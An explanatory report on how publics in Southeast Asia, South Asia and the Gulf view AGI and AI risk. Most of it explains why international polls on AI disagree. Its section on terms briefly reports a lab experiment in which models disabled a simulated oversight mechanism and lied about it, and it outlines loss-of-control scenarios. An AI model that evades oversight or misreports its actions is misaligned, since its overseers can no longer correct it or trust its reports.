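# How publics in Southeast Asia, South Asia and the Gulf understand AGI and AI risk

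## The regions, the terms and the question

Public understanding of advanced AI covers what ordinary people believe about machines that may match or outdo human thinking, and what they hope for and fear from them. About a third of humanity lives in Southeast Asia, South Asia and the Gulf, but almost none of the leading AI systems come from there. Researchers, campaigners and some governments want international rules to keep AI from doing grave harm. Support for such rules in these regions depends on what people there think about AI, where they got their ideas and how much their governments listen to them.

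### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. There is no agreed test for it, and even careful definitions differ in how much they require. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than thirty countries and international bodies, requires human-level performance "on all or almost all cognitive tasks". *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025) adopts a UN panel's looser wording, which requires parity in "diverse cognitive tasks".

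A survey question about "AGI" has no fixed meaning in any country, because people who work in AI disagree about what the term covers. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI that "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, said that it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man offered a definition or a test. Researchers interviewed by Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* also disagree. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came years ago with the first large language models. Joscha Bach, who has worked on the idea since before companies took it up, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn far more from far less reading.

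The technology is strong, whatever one calls it. By December 2026 the leading models work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. On ARC-AGI-3, a test that places an agent in unfamiliar environments without written instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between steps. Less than a year earlier, Bengio and colleagues reported that coding agents could reliably complete only some tasks of about half an hour.

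Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It would outperform people in chemistry, law, military planning and persuasion at once, by the kind of margin a pocket calculator has in arithmetic. In everyday usage, people blur the two terms. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or are really asking whether the machine is conscious.

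Loss of control is the risk that advanced AI acts against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop it. Researchers have produced small versions of this behaviour in the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which models were told to reach a goal "at all costs". The models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, gave false accounts of what they had done. The fear is that AI could act this way in the real world, on a scale nobody could reverse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes a slower form of loss of control, in which people passively cede it. For example, a ministry might let AI draft, check and approve its decisions until no official could do the work.

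Experts disagree about how likely any of this is, so it is reasonable for members of the public to have no firm view of the risk. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, judged that the systems of the time lacked the necessary abilities. The *Singapore Consensus*, published in August 2026, reports early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems are an imminent concern. Two months later, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rated the scenarios only weakly plausible, but recommended that regulators keep watching for the abilities they would require.

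An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, such as a pandemic that kills everyone or a worldwide tyranny that can never be overthrown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), then a research centre at Oxford, acknowledged that the phrase is jargon and that "extinction risk" would be clear to everyone. Campaigners used the plainer word "extinction" in the one-sentence statement in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which put extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. Loss of control could lead to an existential catastrophe. People could also cause one deliberately, for instance with a weapon that AI helped them design.

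Present harms are the damage AI already causes or contributes to, such as scams, deepfakes (fake audio or video of real people), job losses and surveillance. In a typical scam, a fraudster clones a daughter's voice and phones her father for money. Bengio and colleagues find that AI-assisted scams, blackmail and fake intimate images are well documented, but data on how common they are remain limited. The evidence on jobs is mixed. Studies from the United States and Denmark show no effect on total employment, while other research finds fewer openings for young workers in the most exposed occupations.

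Present harms from AI are hard to separate from the dangers of advanced AI, especially in poorer countries. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda et al., 2024) expects stronger systems to worsen poverty, armed conflict, authoritarian rule, manipulation and cultural dependence, and lists loss of control last. It argues that poor countries have grown by selling cheap labour, which led companies in rich countries to move telephone sales and IT services there, and that they will lose this advantage if AI lets those companies bring the work home and automate it for less. A person in Manila who calls AI dangerous may therefore be thinking of the loss of call-centre jobs rather than a machine that resists shutdown.

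Safety measures are rules or agreements meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. A mild example is incident reporting, in which a developer records and shares cases where its system failed or somebody misused it. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a strict one, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is "strong public buy-in". The second condition makes public opinion part of the rule but does not specify which public.

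### The countries

Southeast Asia comprises the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN): Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste and Vietnam. South Asia comprises Afghanistan, Bangladesh, Bhutan, India, the Maldives, Nepal, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. The Gulf monarchies are Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

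These countries have little in common. Singapore, Brunei and the Gulf monarchies are rich, Malaysia and Thailand are middle-income, and Afghanistan, Myanmar, Nepal and Timor-Leste are poor. ASEAN's *Digital Outlook* (2026) describes some members as advancing in digital finance while others are still building basic systems. AI use tends to rise with income. Microsoft estimates, in figures that Bengio and colleagues reproduce, that more than half of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore use AI tools, compared with fewer than one in ten in many lower-income economies. These estimates rely largely on data from Windows computers, with a correction for phones, so they are least certain where most people go online by phone.

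Language determines which news and chatbots people can use. Educated readers in Singapore, the Philippines, India and Pakistan can follow the English-language press, while most Indonesians, Thais and Vietnamese get their news in their own languages. India's constitution lists 22 languages. AI systems perform worse in languages that are scarce in their training data. In the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, most residents are foreigners, many of them South Asian, so "public opinion" there can mean the views of a small number of citizens or those of a much larger foreign population without political rights.

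Press freedom does not track a country's wealth or whether it holds elections. Reporters Without Borders ranks 180 countries each year by the conditions in which journalists work. Timor-Leste ranked highest in ASEAN in 2026, at 30th, followed by Thailand at 92nd, according to Thai PBS World's *Thai press freedom on the slide* (2026). Vietnam ranked lowest in ASEAN, at 174th, according to Seasia's *This Country Leads Press Freedom in Southeast Asia* (2026). In South Asia, Kashmir Times' *Press Freedom Falls to a 25-Year Low Worldwide* (2026) lists Sri Lanka at 134th, Bangladesh at 152nd, Pakistan at 153rd and India at 157th. Gulf rankings range from 75th for Qatar to 176th for Saudi Arabia, according to The New Arab's *Post-Assad Syria sees improvement in press freedoms amid worldwide decline* (2026). India, which holds competitive national elections, ranked 82 places below Qatar, which is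 ruled by an emir.

Most of the companies that build the strongest models are American. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead, followed by Chinese developers. Bengio and colleagues name twelve language systems as examples of general-purpose AI. Five are Chinese, three are American, and there is one each from Canada, France, South Korea and Switzerland. None comes from Southeast Asia, South Asia or the Gulf.

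These countries play quite different roles in the AI industry. Most of them use other people's systems. Malaysia and Singapore host data centres for foreign companies. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates invest state wealth in AI, and the Saudis and Emiratis also want to host very large data centres. India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates also fund their own models, partly to serve their own languages. Governments that hope to build or host AI have additional reasons to dislike strict limits, compared with those whose countries only use it.

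### From company news to government positions

Events at AI companies become news, news and daily use of AI shape public opinion, and opinion and national interest shape what governments say and sign. The release of Astra shows how this might happen. OpenAI presents the model, and the company's president talks about AGI. News agencies report the remark, and an editor in Dhaka decides whether to run it, cut it or add a local angle. A reader sees the headline, but she may also have used a chatbot that morning to write a job application, and that experience may influence her more. Pollsters then measure the general mood, which is hopeful across much of Asia. A minister considers that mood along with jobs, foreign investment and relations with Washington and Beijing before the country takes a position.

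Any of these links may be weak. The editor may ignore the story, or print foreign copy that few people finish. Where the state controls the press, influence can also run the other way, from the government to the news and from the news to opinion. State Media Monitor's *State Media in the Middle East* (2026), which covers fourteen countries and territories, including all six Gulf monarchies, is subtitled "A Region Built on State Control". Pressure can come through the courts as well as through ownership. In Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, political and business elites use abusive lawsuits against journalists, according to Reporters Without Borders' *2026 RSF Index* (2026). In such countries, agreement between citizens and ministers about AI is poor evidence that public opinion influenced the ministers.

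The step from opinion to policy is probably the most doubtful. Monarchs govern the Gulf states and Brunei, communist parties govern Vietnam and Laos without rivals, the army dominates Myanmar and the Taliban rule Afghanistan. Leaders there may watch public opinion because they fear unrest, but voters cannot remove them over AI policy. Public opinion can affect policy more directly in India, Indonesia or the Philippines, though even there someone who worries about AI may well vote on the price of rice. Polls from these regions are therefore better evidence of what people would accept than of what their governments will do.

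### Why these countries matter to an agreement

The 25 countries hold about one in eight of the 193 seats in the UN General Assembly. The Assembly's resolutions on AI do not bind states, so these votes give the countries standing more than the power to set rules.

Their markets carry more weight with companies. Southeast Asia alone has over 700 million people, and Chua and colleagues put internet use there at more than 73% in 2024. India has even more people. A developer that wants those customers has a reason to meet their governments' conditions, such as testing before release or reporting accidents afterwards.

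Training a leading model takes great numbers of specialised chips, so an agreement to limit such training works only if inspectors can find out where the chips are and what they are being used for. Malaysia assembles and tests chips, and several of the 25 countries host data centres or plan to. If the United States and China capped the size of training runs and a Gulf state did not join the agreement, a developer could try to move its work there and fund it with Gulf capital. The American government could block much of this through its controls on chip exports, but closing the loophole would be easier if the host government signed too.

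Legitimacy is harder to measure. Chua and colleagues argue that the United States, China and Europe are setting the rules because they have the computing power, talent and money, and that Southeast Asia must speak up before those rules are settled. India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates already have nominees on the expert panel behind the *International AI Safety Report*, and India hosted the global AI summit in February 2026. But advising on a scientific review is much less than negotiating a treaty. Governments may resist limits they had no part in writing, especially if those limits seem to preserve the lead of countries that already have the technology.

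The United States and China may be able to reach a first agreement without countries such as Bangladesh or Oman, because the two would cover most of the leading developers by themselves. Leaving other countries out becomes harder to justify as the cost of building powerful systems falls and more countries acquire the means. The 25 countries also differ in how much they could affect an agreement. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could weaken one with their money and data centres, and India could do so with its market and engineers. Bhutan and Timor-Leste could do little to obstruct an agreement, though their people would be affected by it.

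## How international polls on AI are made, and why they disagree

Each pollster asks people in many countries the same questions so that researchers can compare the answers, but results on AI from different pollsters often look contradictory. Ipsos' *71% Indians Say AI's Societal Benefits Outweigh Environmental Costs* (2026), a press release on the market-research company's yearly AI Monitor, reports that 82% of urban Indians say they understand what AI is. In Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025), only 14% of Indian adults say they have heard or read a lot about it. Southeast Asia is among the most hopeful regions in the Ipsos data, but it is less hopeful than the world average in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), a survey that Gallup conducts for the British safety charity. Most of the disagreement arises because the pollsters interviewed different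 kinds of people and asked them different questions.

### How a poll produces a percentage

A pollster first decides which people the poll should describe. The World Risk Poll covers everyone aged 15 and over. The AI Monitor excludes people over 74 in most countries, and people under 21 in Indonesia and Singapore and under 20 in Thailand. The pollster then needs a sample, a small group that represents the rest.

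In a probability sample, every adult has a known chance of selection. Where Gallup interviews people face to face, interviewers start at an assigned point, follow a set route from house to house and select one person in each household. Supervisors check at least 30% of these interviews, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation (2024), to make sure the interviewer followed the route and did not lead anyone to an answer. An online panel is much cheaper. The polling company signs up internet users who are willing to answer surveys and picks from among them, so people who do not use the internet have no chance of selection.

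How people are interviewed affects who takes part and what they say. Face-to-face interviewers can reach people who have no phone or cannot read, but some respondents will give a visitor whatever answer seems polite. For the 2025 World Risk Poll, Gallup interviewed people in person in 93 of the 140 places covered and by telephone in another 46, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation (2026). China was the only place where people filled in a questionnaire on the web. Gallup normally interviews by telephone in the Gulf monarchies because almost everyone there has a phone.

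Translators then have to put each question into many languages without making it stronger or weaker, which is hard with words such as "excited" or "concerned". The concept of AI is also hard to convey. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, describe 48 trial interviews that Gallup held in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain before adding AI questions to its 2026 World Poll. Most interviewees took "AI" to mean chatbots. Defining it as computers doing things that usually require human thinking confused them more than it helped. Gallup therefore defined AI by its common uses, such as writing text or creating images, and named tools that people in each country would know.

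The answer options can change a result as much as the question does. Gallup tried asking whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried, and many resisted choosing. One Indian woman put herself at "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A poll that offers only "hopeful" and "worried" would count her as hopeful, but she may well say yes to both if asked about each separately.

Finally, the pollster weights the answers so that the sample matches the census. Suppose women make up half of a country's adults but only 40% of the sample. Each woman's answer then counts 1.25 times (50 divided by 40) and each man's 0.83 times (50 divided by 60). Weighting can correct the proportions of groups within the sample, but it cannot recover the views of people who had no chance of being included. If an online panel includes 20 Indonesian villagers, the pollster can count each of them several times, but the sample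 will still include only villagers who go online and are willing to answer surveys.

### The three designs

The AI Monitor, Pew's Global Attitudes Survey and the World Risk Poll differ at nearly every one of these steps.

| | AI Monitor 2026 | Global Attitudes Survey 2025 | World Risk Poll 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 32 | 25 | 121 (with territories) |
| People | 23,532 | 28,333 outside the United States | 125,911 |
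| Fieldwork | 20 March to 3 April 2026 | 8 January to 26 April 2025, outside the United States | 2021 |
| Coverage of these regions | India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | India, Indonesia | At least twelve countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates |
| Sample | Online panel | National samples of adults | Random national samples, aged 15 and over |
| Usual mode in these regions | Online | Face to face | Face to face, but telephone in the Gulf |
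| What people judged | Products and services using AI | Growing use of AI in daily life | Effect of thinking machines on the country over 20 years |
| Main answers | Agree or disagree | More excited, more concerned, or equally both | Mostly help or mostly harm, with "no opinion" recorded |

The World Risk Poll has by far the widest reach. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in most countries and more in India, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Understanding the Poll*. But Covid-19 restrictions disrupted the fieldwork, and the results are old. Gallup asked the AI question in 2019 and 2021, and Our World in Data's (2023) series for it ends in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. The question's wording is less dated. Gallup described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own", which matches the systems that safety researchers worry about more closely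 than a question on "products and services" does.

Pew's survey is more recent and reaches people who are not online, but it includes only India and Indonesia from these regions. Pew interviewed people in both countries face to face (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, *How People Around the World View AI*, 2025).

The AI Monitor is the only one of the three that repeats its questions every year, which may be why its figures appear so often. Its samples are more representative in some countries than in others. Ipsos (2025) considers those in Japan, the United States and much of Europe representative of adults under 75. Its samples in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand are more urban, more educated or better off than the population. Ipsos advises reading the results from these countries as the views of the more "connected" part of the population.

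### India

The gap between 82% and 14% seems to come mainly from whom the pollsters interviewed, rather than from timing or the online format. Ipsos also polled India in March and April 2025, while Pew's survey was in the field, and 67% claimed a good understanding of AI. Ipsos interviewed about 1,800 of its 2,200 Indian respondents face to face that year, but they all lived in cities and towns and belonged to the upper and middle social classes.

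Pew Research Center's figures show that such a sample cannot represent the country. In its survey, 14% of Indian adults had heard a lot about AI, 32% a little and 35% nothing, while 19% gave no answer. At most 65% could therefore have had any understanding of AI, so even the 67% from the same spring is too high for all Indian adults. The 82% from a year later comes from a sample that Ipsos itself calls urban-centric and of higher socio-economic class. Many Indians were not online. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, only 31% of people in South Asia had used the internet in the previous month.

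An urban sample can reverse a ranking of countries. Outlook Business' *High Awareness, Higher Anxiety* reports on a poll by the research firm Forrester in which 95% of Indians in the country's largest cities knew about AI, compared with 65% of Australians. In Pew's national samples, 46% of Indians had heard at least a little about AI, compared with 97% of Australians.

Polls also disagree partly because their questions are worded differently. Someone who has heard a little about AI and used a chatbot a few times can truthfully agree that she has a good understanding of what AI is, but she would be less likely to say that she has heard a lot about it. The two questions would give different percentages even if the same people answered both.

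On feelings about AI, the two polls are closer than the headlines suggest. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 79% of Indians said that AI products and services excited them and 63% said that they made them nervous. Together the two shares come to 142%, so some people must have agreed with both statements:

79% + 63% − 100% = 42%

In the first survey, between 42% and 63% of Indians were both excited and nervous. Pew asked people to choose between being more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In its Indian sample, 16% were more excited, 19% were more concerned, 39% were equally both and 26% gave no answer. Mixed feelings are common in both surveys, though a headline could use the first to call Indians thrilled and the second to call them slightly worried.

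Some respondents may have formed those feelings during the interview. In Pew's Indian sample, 74% expressed a feeling about AI, although only 46% reported having heard of it. So at least 28% of adults gave an opinion about something they had not reported hearing of, presumably based on the interviewer's one-sentence description. In Indonesia the figure was at least 41%. "Equally concerned and excited" is an easy answer for someone with no opinion, and nobody can tell from the published figures how many people chose it for that reason. Gallup's new World Poll addresses the problem by asking about awareness first. Lau and Nugroho explain that people who have not heard of AI skip the questions on attitudes.

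Comparisons between years are also risky. The share of Indians who said AI excites them rose from 65% in 2025 to 79% in 2026, and the share who said they had a good understanding of it rose from 67% to 82%. Between the surveys, Ipsos replaced an Indian sample interviewed mostly face to face with about 1,000 people on its online platform. Some of the increase may be real, but the change of sample could have produced much of it.

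### Southeast Asia

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses Ipsos data to rank Southeast Asian countries among the world's most optimistic about AI. In Ipsos's 2025 survey, between 67% and 80% of people in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand said AI products excited them, compared with an average of 52% across all 30 countries.

The World Risk Poll found less optimism. In Southeast Asia, 33% expected AI mostly to help people in their country over the next 20 years, compared with 39% worldwide. Roupakia's *Artificial Intelligence in Southeast Asia* (2024) reports that 36% of men in the region expected AI mostly to help, compared with 42% of men worldwide, and 30% of women, compared with 35% worldwide. The region was far from the most optimistic, but it was not especially pessimistic either. It was level with Northern America, also at 33%, and the world figure is high partly because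 of China, where 56% of a very large population expected AI mostly to help.

Differences in who was sampled explain much of the contrast. In the World Risk Poll, 53% of Southeast Asians with a university or college education expected AI mostly to help, compared with 26% of those with only primary schooling (Roupakia, Zhang and colleagues, *AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia*, 2025). Among the whole public, the figure was 48% in Northern and Western Europe and 33% in Northern America. Educated Southeast Asians were therefore more hopeful than the general public in those regions, even though Southeast Asia as a whole was below the world average. The Ipsos ranking makes roughly this comparison, although its Southeast Asian panels also include people without degrees.

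There is some evidence against this explanation. An online survey of AI at work in 47 countries, which was run by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG and is also reproduced by Stanford HAI, likewise found more trust and use in emerging economies. The differences held after the researchers allowed for age and education. However, this adjustment compares graduates who are online in one country with graduates who are online in another, so it cannot show what people outside the panel think. The World Risk Poll did reach such people, and it found that educated Southeast Asians were no more hopeful than educated people elsewhere (53% against 56%).

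Timing is a weaker explanation. The World Risk Poll's question predates the public release of ChatGPT and its rivals, and opinion may well have warmed since, but the two kinds of poll already disagreed in 2021 and still did in 2025. The World Economic Forum's *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022) presents an Ipsos survey of 28 countries from November and December 2021, the same year Gallup found several of the world's poorest regions the most wary. In spring 2025, 80% of Indonesians on the Ipsos panel were excited about AI products, while in Pew's face-to-face sample 32% of Indonesians were more concerned than excited and 14% were more excited than concerned.

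The time horizon probably matters, but no poll isolates its effect. A person may enjoy a translation app today and still fear what thinking machines will do to the country by 2041. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 39% to 51% of respondents in the four Southeast Asian countries expected AI to improve the national job market within three to five years. That is about 30 points below the share of the same respondents in each country who called AI products exciting. The two questions also differed in subject and answer options (people could reply that the job market would stay the same), so the time horizon alone cannot explain the gap.

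"Don't know" answers make Southeast Asia look more pessimistic about AI than it is. They explain about half of the gap between the region and the world average in the share of people who expected AI to mostly help. In Southeast Asia, 33% expected it to mostly help and 27% expected it to mostly harm, which leaves about 40% who took neither side. Worldwide, the figures were 39% and 28%, which leaves about a third. Among people who took a side, 55% in Southeast Asia (33 out of 60) and 58% worldwide (39 out of 67) expected help, so the gap shrinks from six percentage points to three.

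Ipsos's choice of countries does not explain why its results for Southeast Asia are more hopeful than the World Risk Poll's. Ipsos leaves out Vietnam, Cambodia, Laos and the Philippines, but Vietnam was the most hopeful country in the region in the World Risk Poll. Indonesia and Malaysia, which Ipsos includes, were among the three where more people expected harm than help.

### Acquiescence

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a survey statement whatever its content. People may agree out of politeness, because they are in a hurry, or because they have no view and "agree" feels safer than "disagree". This tendency is stronger in some cultures than in others, so it is a particular problem for international comparisons. Most of the AI Monitor consists of statements to agree or disagree with, and many of them are favourable to AI, so a country whose people agree readily will look enthusiastic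 about it.

One way to test whether people are agreeing out of habit is to see if they agree with statements that pull in opposite directions. In India in 2025, Ipsos put ten statements to its sample, and between 65% and 67% agreed with each. About two-thirds said they understood AI, and similar shares said that it excited them, that it unnerved them, that they trusted it not to discriminate, and that they trusted other people not to discriminate. In Britain, agreement with the same ten statements ranged from 33% to 82%. Ten separate opinions are unlikely to fall within two points of each other in a country as varied as India, so a large part of the sample was probably agreeing out of habit.

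The evidence for Southeast Asia is more mixed. Between 62% and 71% of people in the four countries agreed that they trusted other people not to discriminate, against an average of 45% across all the countries. That statement is not about AI, so the high figures suggest either unusual trust in other people or a general readiness to agree. But Indonesians did not agree with every statement, as 80% found AI products exciting and only 43% found them unnerving.

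A rough correction for the habit of agreeing is to subtract the share who are nervous from the share who are excited. If the habit inflates both answers equally, it cancels out. In 2025 the result was +37 points in Indonesia, +22 in Malaysia, +21 in Thailand and +9 in Singapore. It was zero in India and −26 in the United States. So the habit of agreeing can account for India's apparent enthusiasm that year, but not for Southeast Asia's. Connected Southeast Asians do seem to be more hopeful than Americans, but these results don't show that the rest of the region is too.

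Pollsters can avoid most acquiescence, the tendency to say yes regardless of the question, by making people choose between opposites, as Pew did, but people with no opinion then tend to pick the middle answer. After its trial interviews, Gallup chose separate yes-or-no questions about whether AI makes people feel happy, sad, worried and so on. These will record mixed feelings much better but allow acquiescence on every question.

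### Rules for reading a figure

- Find out who could have been in the sample before reading the percentage. The headline of the 2026 Ipsos release refers to "Indians", while the text below it mostly refers to "Urban Indians".
- Look for the date of the interviews, which may be years before the date of publication. Roupakia published the World Risk Poll's AI figures in November 2024, on a page that also describes the poll's 2024 edition. The figures are from 2021.
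- Read the whole question, including the answers on offer. "Excited about AI products" and "AI will mostly help my country over 20 years" are different opinions, and a person can hold one without the other.
- Check how many people gave no answer. If the number is large, work out the result again among those who took a side, and give both versions.
- Where the pollster used statements to agree with, find one that points the opposite way and subtract.
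- Ignore small differences. Ipsos gives a margin of plus or minus 5 points for a sample of 500, the size it uses in each of the four Southeast Asian countries. For a change between two such samples the margin is about 7 points. Neither margin allows for the people whom the panel leaves out.
- Ask how the pollster combined the countries. The Ipsos average gives Singapore the same weight as India. Pew reports the median, the middle country in the list. In the World Risk Poll's world figures, large populations count for more.
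- Do not stretch a result across a border. Neither Ipsos in 2026 nor Pew in 2025 polled Pakistan, Bangladesh, the Philippines, Vietnam or any of the Gulf monarchies, so a claim about "Asian optimism" that rests on their surveys leaves out several hundred million people.

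## What people hope and fear from AI

Most people polled in these regions are both hopeful and worried about AI. They expect it to save them time and help their country's economy, but they worry about losing work, about scams and fakes, and about relying on a machine to think for them. The balance between hope and worry varies a great deal between countries. Nearly all the polls reached city dwellers with internet access better than anyone else.

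### Southeast Asia

For the 2026 AI Monitor, Ipsos polled about 500 people online in each of four Southeast Asian countries in March and April. Ipsos' *AI in Asia* (2026) shows more excitement than nervousness in all four, though only slightly more in Singapore.

| Country | Excited about AI products | Nervous about AI products | More benefits than drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 76% | Much lower than in Thailand | Most agree |
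| Thailand | 77% | 61% | Most agree |
| Malaysia | 71% | 53% | Not stated |
| Singapore | 61% | 58% | Not stated |

Excitement about AI exceeded nervousness by less in 2026 than in 2025 in Thailand (16 points, down from 21), Malaysia (18, down from 22) and Singapore (3, down from 9). Samples of this size can produce such shifts by chance, but all three were in the same direction. Another index, by the polling network WIN, also suggests growing unease in Malaysia. The country's score for comfort with AI fell from 42.5 to 38.7 between 2025 and 2026, even as its overall AI score rose from 60.5 to 67.4, according to The Star's *South-East Asians are very worried about AI*.

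Fear for one's own job follows a different pattern. Between October 2025 and January 2026, members of Gallup International asked 60,458 adults in 61 countries whether they worried that AI could replace their jobs. Gallup International, which Gallup Pakistan describes as a network of more than 65 polling organisations, is separate from the American company Gallup, which conducts the World Risk Poll. Worldwide, 36% were worried and 46% were not. The network's net score, the share worried minus the share not worried, was −9 after rounding.

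Southeast Asia had the highest score for AI job fears of any region, at +27, and the Philippines had the highest of any country, at +61, according to The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions*. A score of +61 means at least 61% of the Filipino sample was worried. Indonesia scored +36, Malaysia +9 and Thailand +2.

The regional score appears to be the plain average of those four countries:

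(61 + 36 + 9 + 2) ÷ 4 = 27

The score therefore gives Malaysia as much weight as Indonesia, which has about eight times as many people. Weighting by population would raise the score, because the two most worried countries are also the two largest. The score also hides how much the countries differ. In Thailand, worried people barely outnumbered unworried people.

Thais were much more nervous than Indonesians about AI products but much less worried about their jobs, so a question about nervousness cannot substitute for one about job worries. The contrast may partly reflect differences between the samples. Still, people can enjoy using a chatbot and also fear that their employer will replace them with it. The head of the firm that polled Malaysia for Gallup International, See Toh Wai Yu, told The Star that such anxiety reflects doubt that workers can change skills quickly enough, not resistance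 to the technology.

Fears about jobs were more widespread in the Philippines than in any other country in Gallup International's survey. The AI Monitor does not cover the Philippines, so the common picture of Southeast Asia as optimistic leaves these fears out. They may be because many Filipinos work in the call centres and back offices whose tasks Abungu and colleagues expect companies in rich countries to automate, but no poll has tested this explanation.

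In a survey of working professionals, more people chose over-dependence on AI or privacy as a concern than job loss. The polling company Milieu Insight surveyed 500 professionals in each of six countries from 2 to 10 February 2026. Human Resources Online's *Over-dependence on AI ranks as the top concern across Southeast Asian markets* reports that 53% chose over-dependence, 40% privacy and 34% job loss. The shares total more than 100%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one concern.

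| Country | Over-dependence (Milieu) | Job loss (Milieu) | Net worry about own job (Gallup International) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 61% | 34% | +36 |
| Thailand | 55% | 33% | +2 |
| Philippines | 53% | 42% | +61 |
| Vietnam | 50% | 24% | – |
| Malaysia | 49% | 33% | +9 |
| Singapore | 49% | 39% | – |

In Milieu's survey, over-dependence on AI ranked above job loss as a worry in all six countries, even the Philippines. Gallup International asked only about jobs, so its results can't be used to compare job loss with other worries. Milieu's respondents were also professionals, many of them in large or multinational companies. Only 10% thought AI might replace them entirely in the next five years, while 26% expected it to automate significant parts of their role and 51% expected it to save them time on repetitive work. People with less secure work might well have ranked the dangers differently.

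Vietnam was the most hopeful of the six countries, with 66% of Milieu's respondents there optimistic about AI's broader impact, compared with 54% across the whole survey. *Vietnam workers keenest on AI in South-east Asia* (See, 2026) reported in June that 36% of Vietnamese workers in a separate survey used generative AI nearly every day, the highest rate among the Southeast Asian countries covered. Singaporean workers were among the most sceptical that AI makes people more productive, and they were wary about job security.

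### Singapore

Singapore has the most detailed evidence of any country in the region. *Navigating Public Opinion on AI in Singapore* (Sagun Trajano, Seet and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey of 1,014 adults, conducted in May 2024 for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies. About 65% agreed that AI will do good, and 51% agreed that people will use it to cause harm. Foreign residents without permanent residence made up only 2.5% of the sample but make up a far larger share of the city's population. The results are therefore weak evidence of what construction workers and domestic helpers from poorer parts of Asia think.

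The researchers also asked people to name harms in their own words. Of the 1,016 answers, 46% concerned cybersecurity threats such as scams and cybercrime. Another 33% named social harms, a category that combines over-reliance, job loss and misinformation. Military use accounted for 7% and abuse by authoritarian governments for less than 2%. Of the benefits people named, 42% were about efficiency and productivity.

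Scams barely appear in the Milieu results, probably because Milieu asked about AI at work, while people encounter scams at home, on their phones. An Ipsos poll for Google in September and October 2025, with about 1,000 online respondents in each country, is consistent with this explanation. In Singapore, 22% said AI was having a negative effect on the security of information and systems, compared with 10% who said the same about the way people work.

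In a study by Sagun Trajano and colleagues, education was the strongest predictor of whether a person recognised AI's potential for harm, and people with advanced degrees recognised it most. This casts doubt on the researchers' suggestion that public fear probably comes from a lack of knowledge about AI, since the least educated should then have been the most alarmed. Teaching people about AI may therefore make their worries better informed without reducing them.

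Young Singaporeans appear less keen on AI than older ones. The news site AsiaOne polled 1,347 Singaporeans between 30 December 2025 and 10 February 2026 for *Young adults under 35 report lowest AI adoption* (2026). Among working respondents under 35, 39% did not use generative AI in their jobs at all, while more than eight in ten older workers used it at least sometimes. Respondents also rated AI's likely effect on people's thinking and reasoning over the next ten years, from −2 to +2. The average was −0.75 among those under 35 and positive among older groups.

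One survey by a news site, AsiaOne, is weak evidence that young people are turning away from AI, and a 2024 survey by Sagun Trajano and colleagues found that younger people used AI more. The two surveys sampled different places, so the difference between them may not reflect a change in opinion. But young people gave AsiaOne specific reasons for their doubts. A 27-year-old executive assistant said that checking AI's text often took longer than writing her own, and others worried that students were letting AI think for them.

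### South Asia

India's internet users are among the keenest in the world on AI. In the Google poll, 86% of Indian respondents had used an AI tool in the previous year, and 69% leaned towards excitement rather than concern. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a 47-country survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, found that 92% of its Indian sample used AI at least every few months. It surveyed about 1,000 people online in each country between November 2024 and January 2025. In the months that followed, Pew found that fewer than half of Indian adults had heard of AI, so these respondents do not represent the whole country.

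Worry has grown even among Indians who use the technology. In Ipsos data reproduced by Stanford HAI, nervousness about AI products in India rose 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the largest increase in any country surveyed. Excitement rose by only two points.

Indian opinion on AI and jobs seems contradictory. In the 2026 AI Monitor, 65% of Indian respondents expected AI to improve the economy, and Indians were more positive about its effect on their own work than on the job market as a whole. But in Gallup International's survey, India scored +40 on worry about being replaced by AI, second only to the Philippines, so at least 40% of Indian respondents had this worry.

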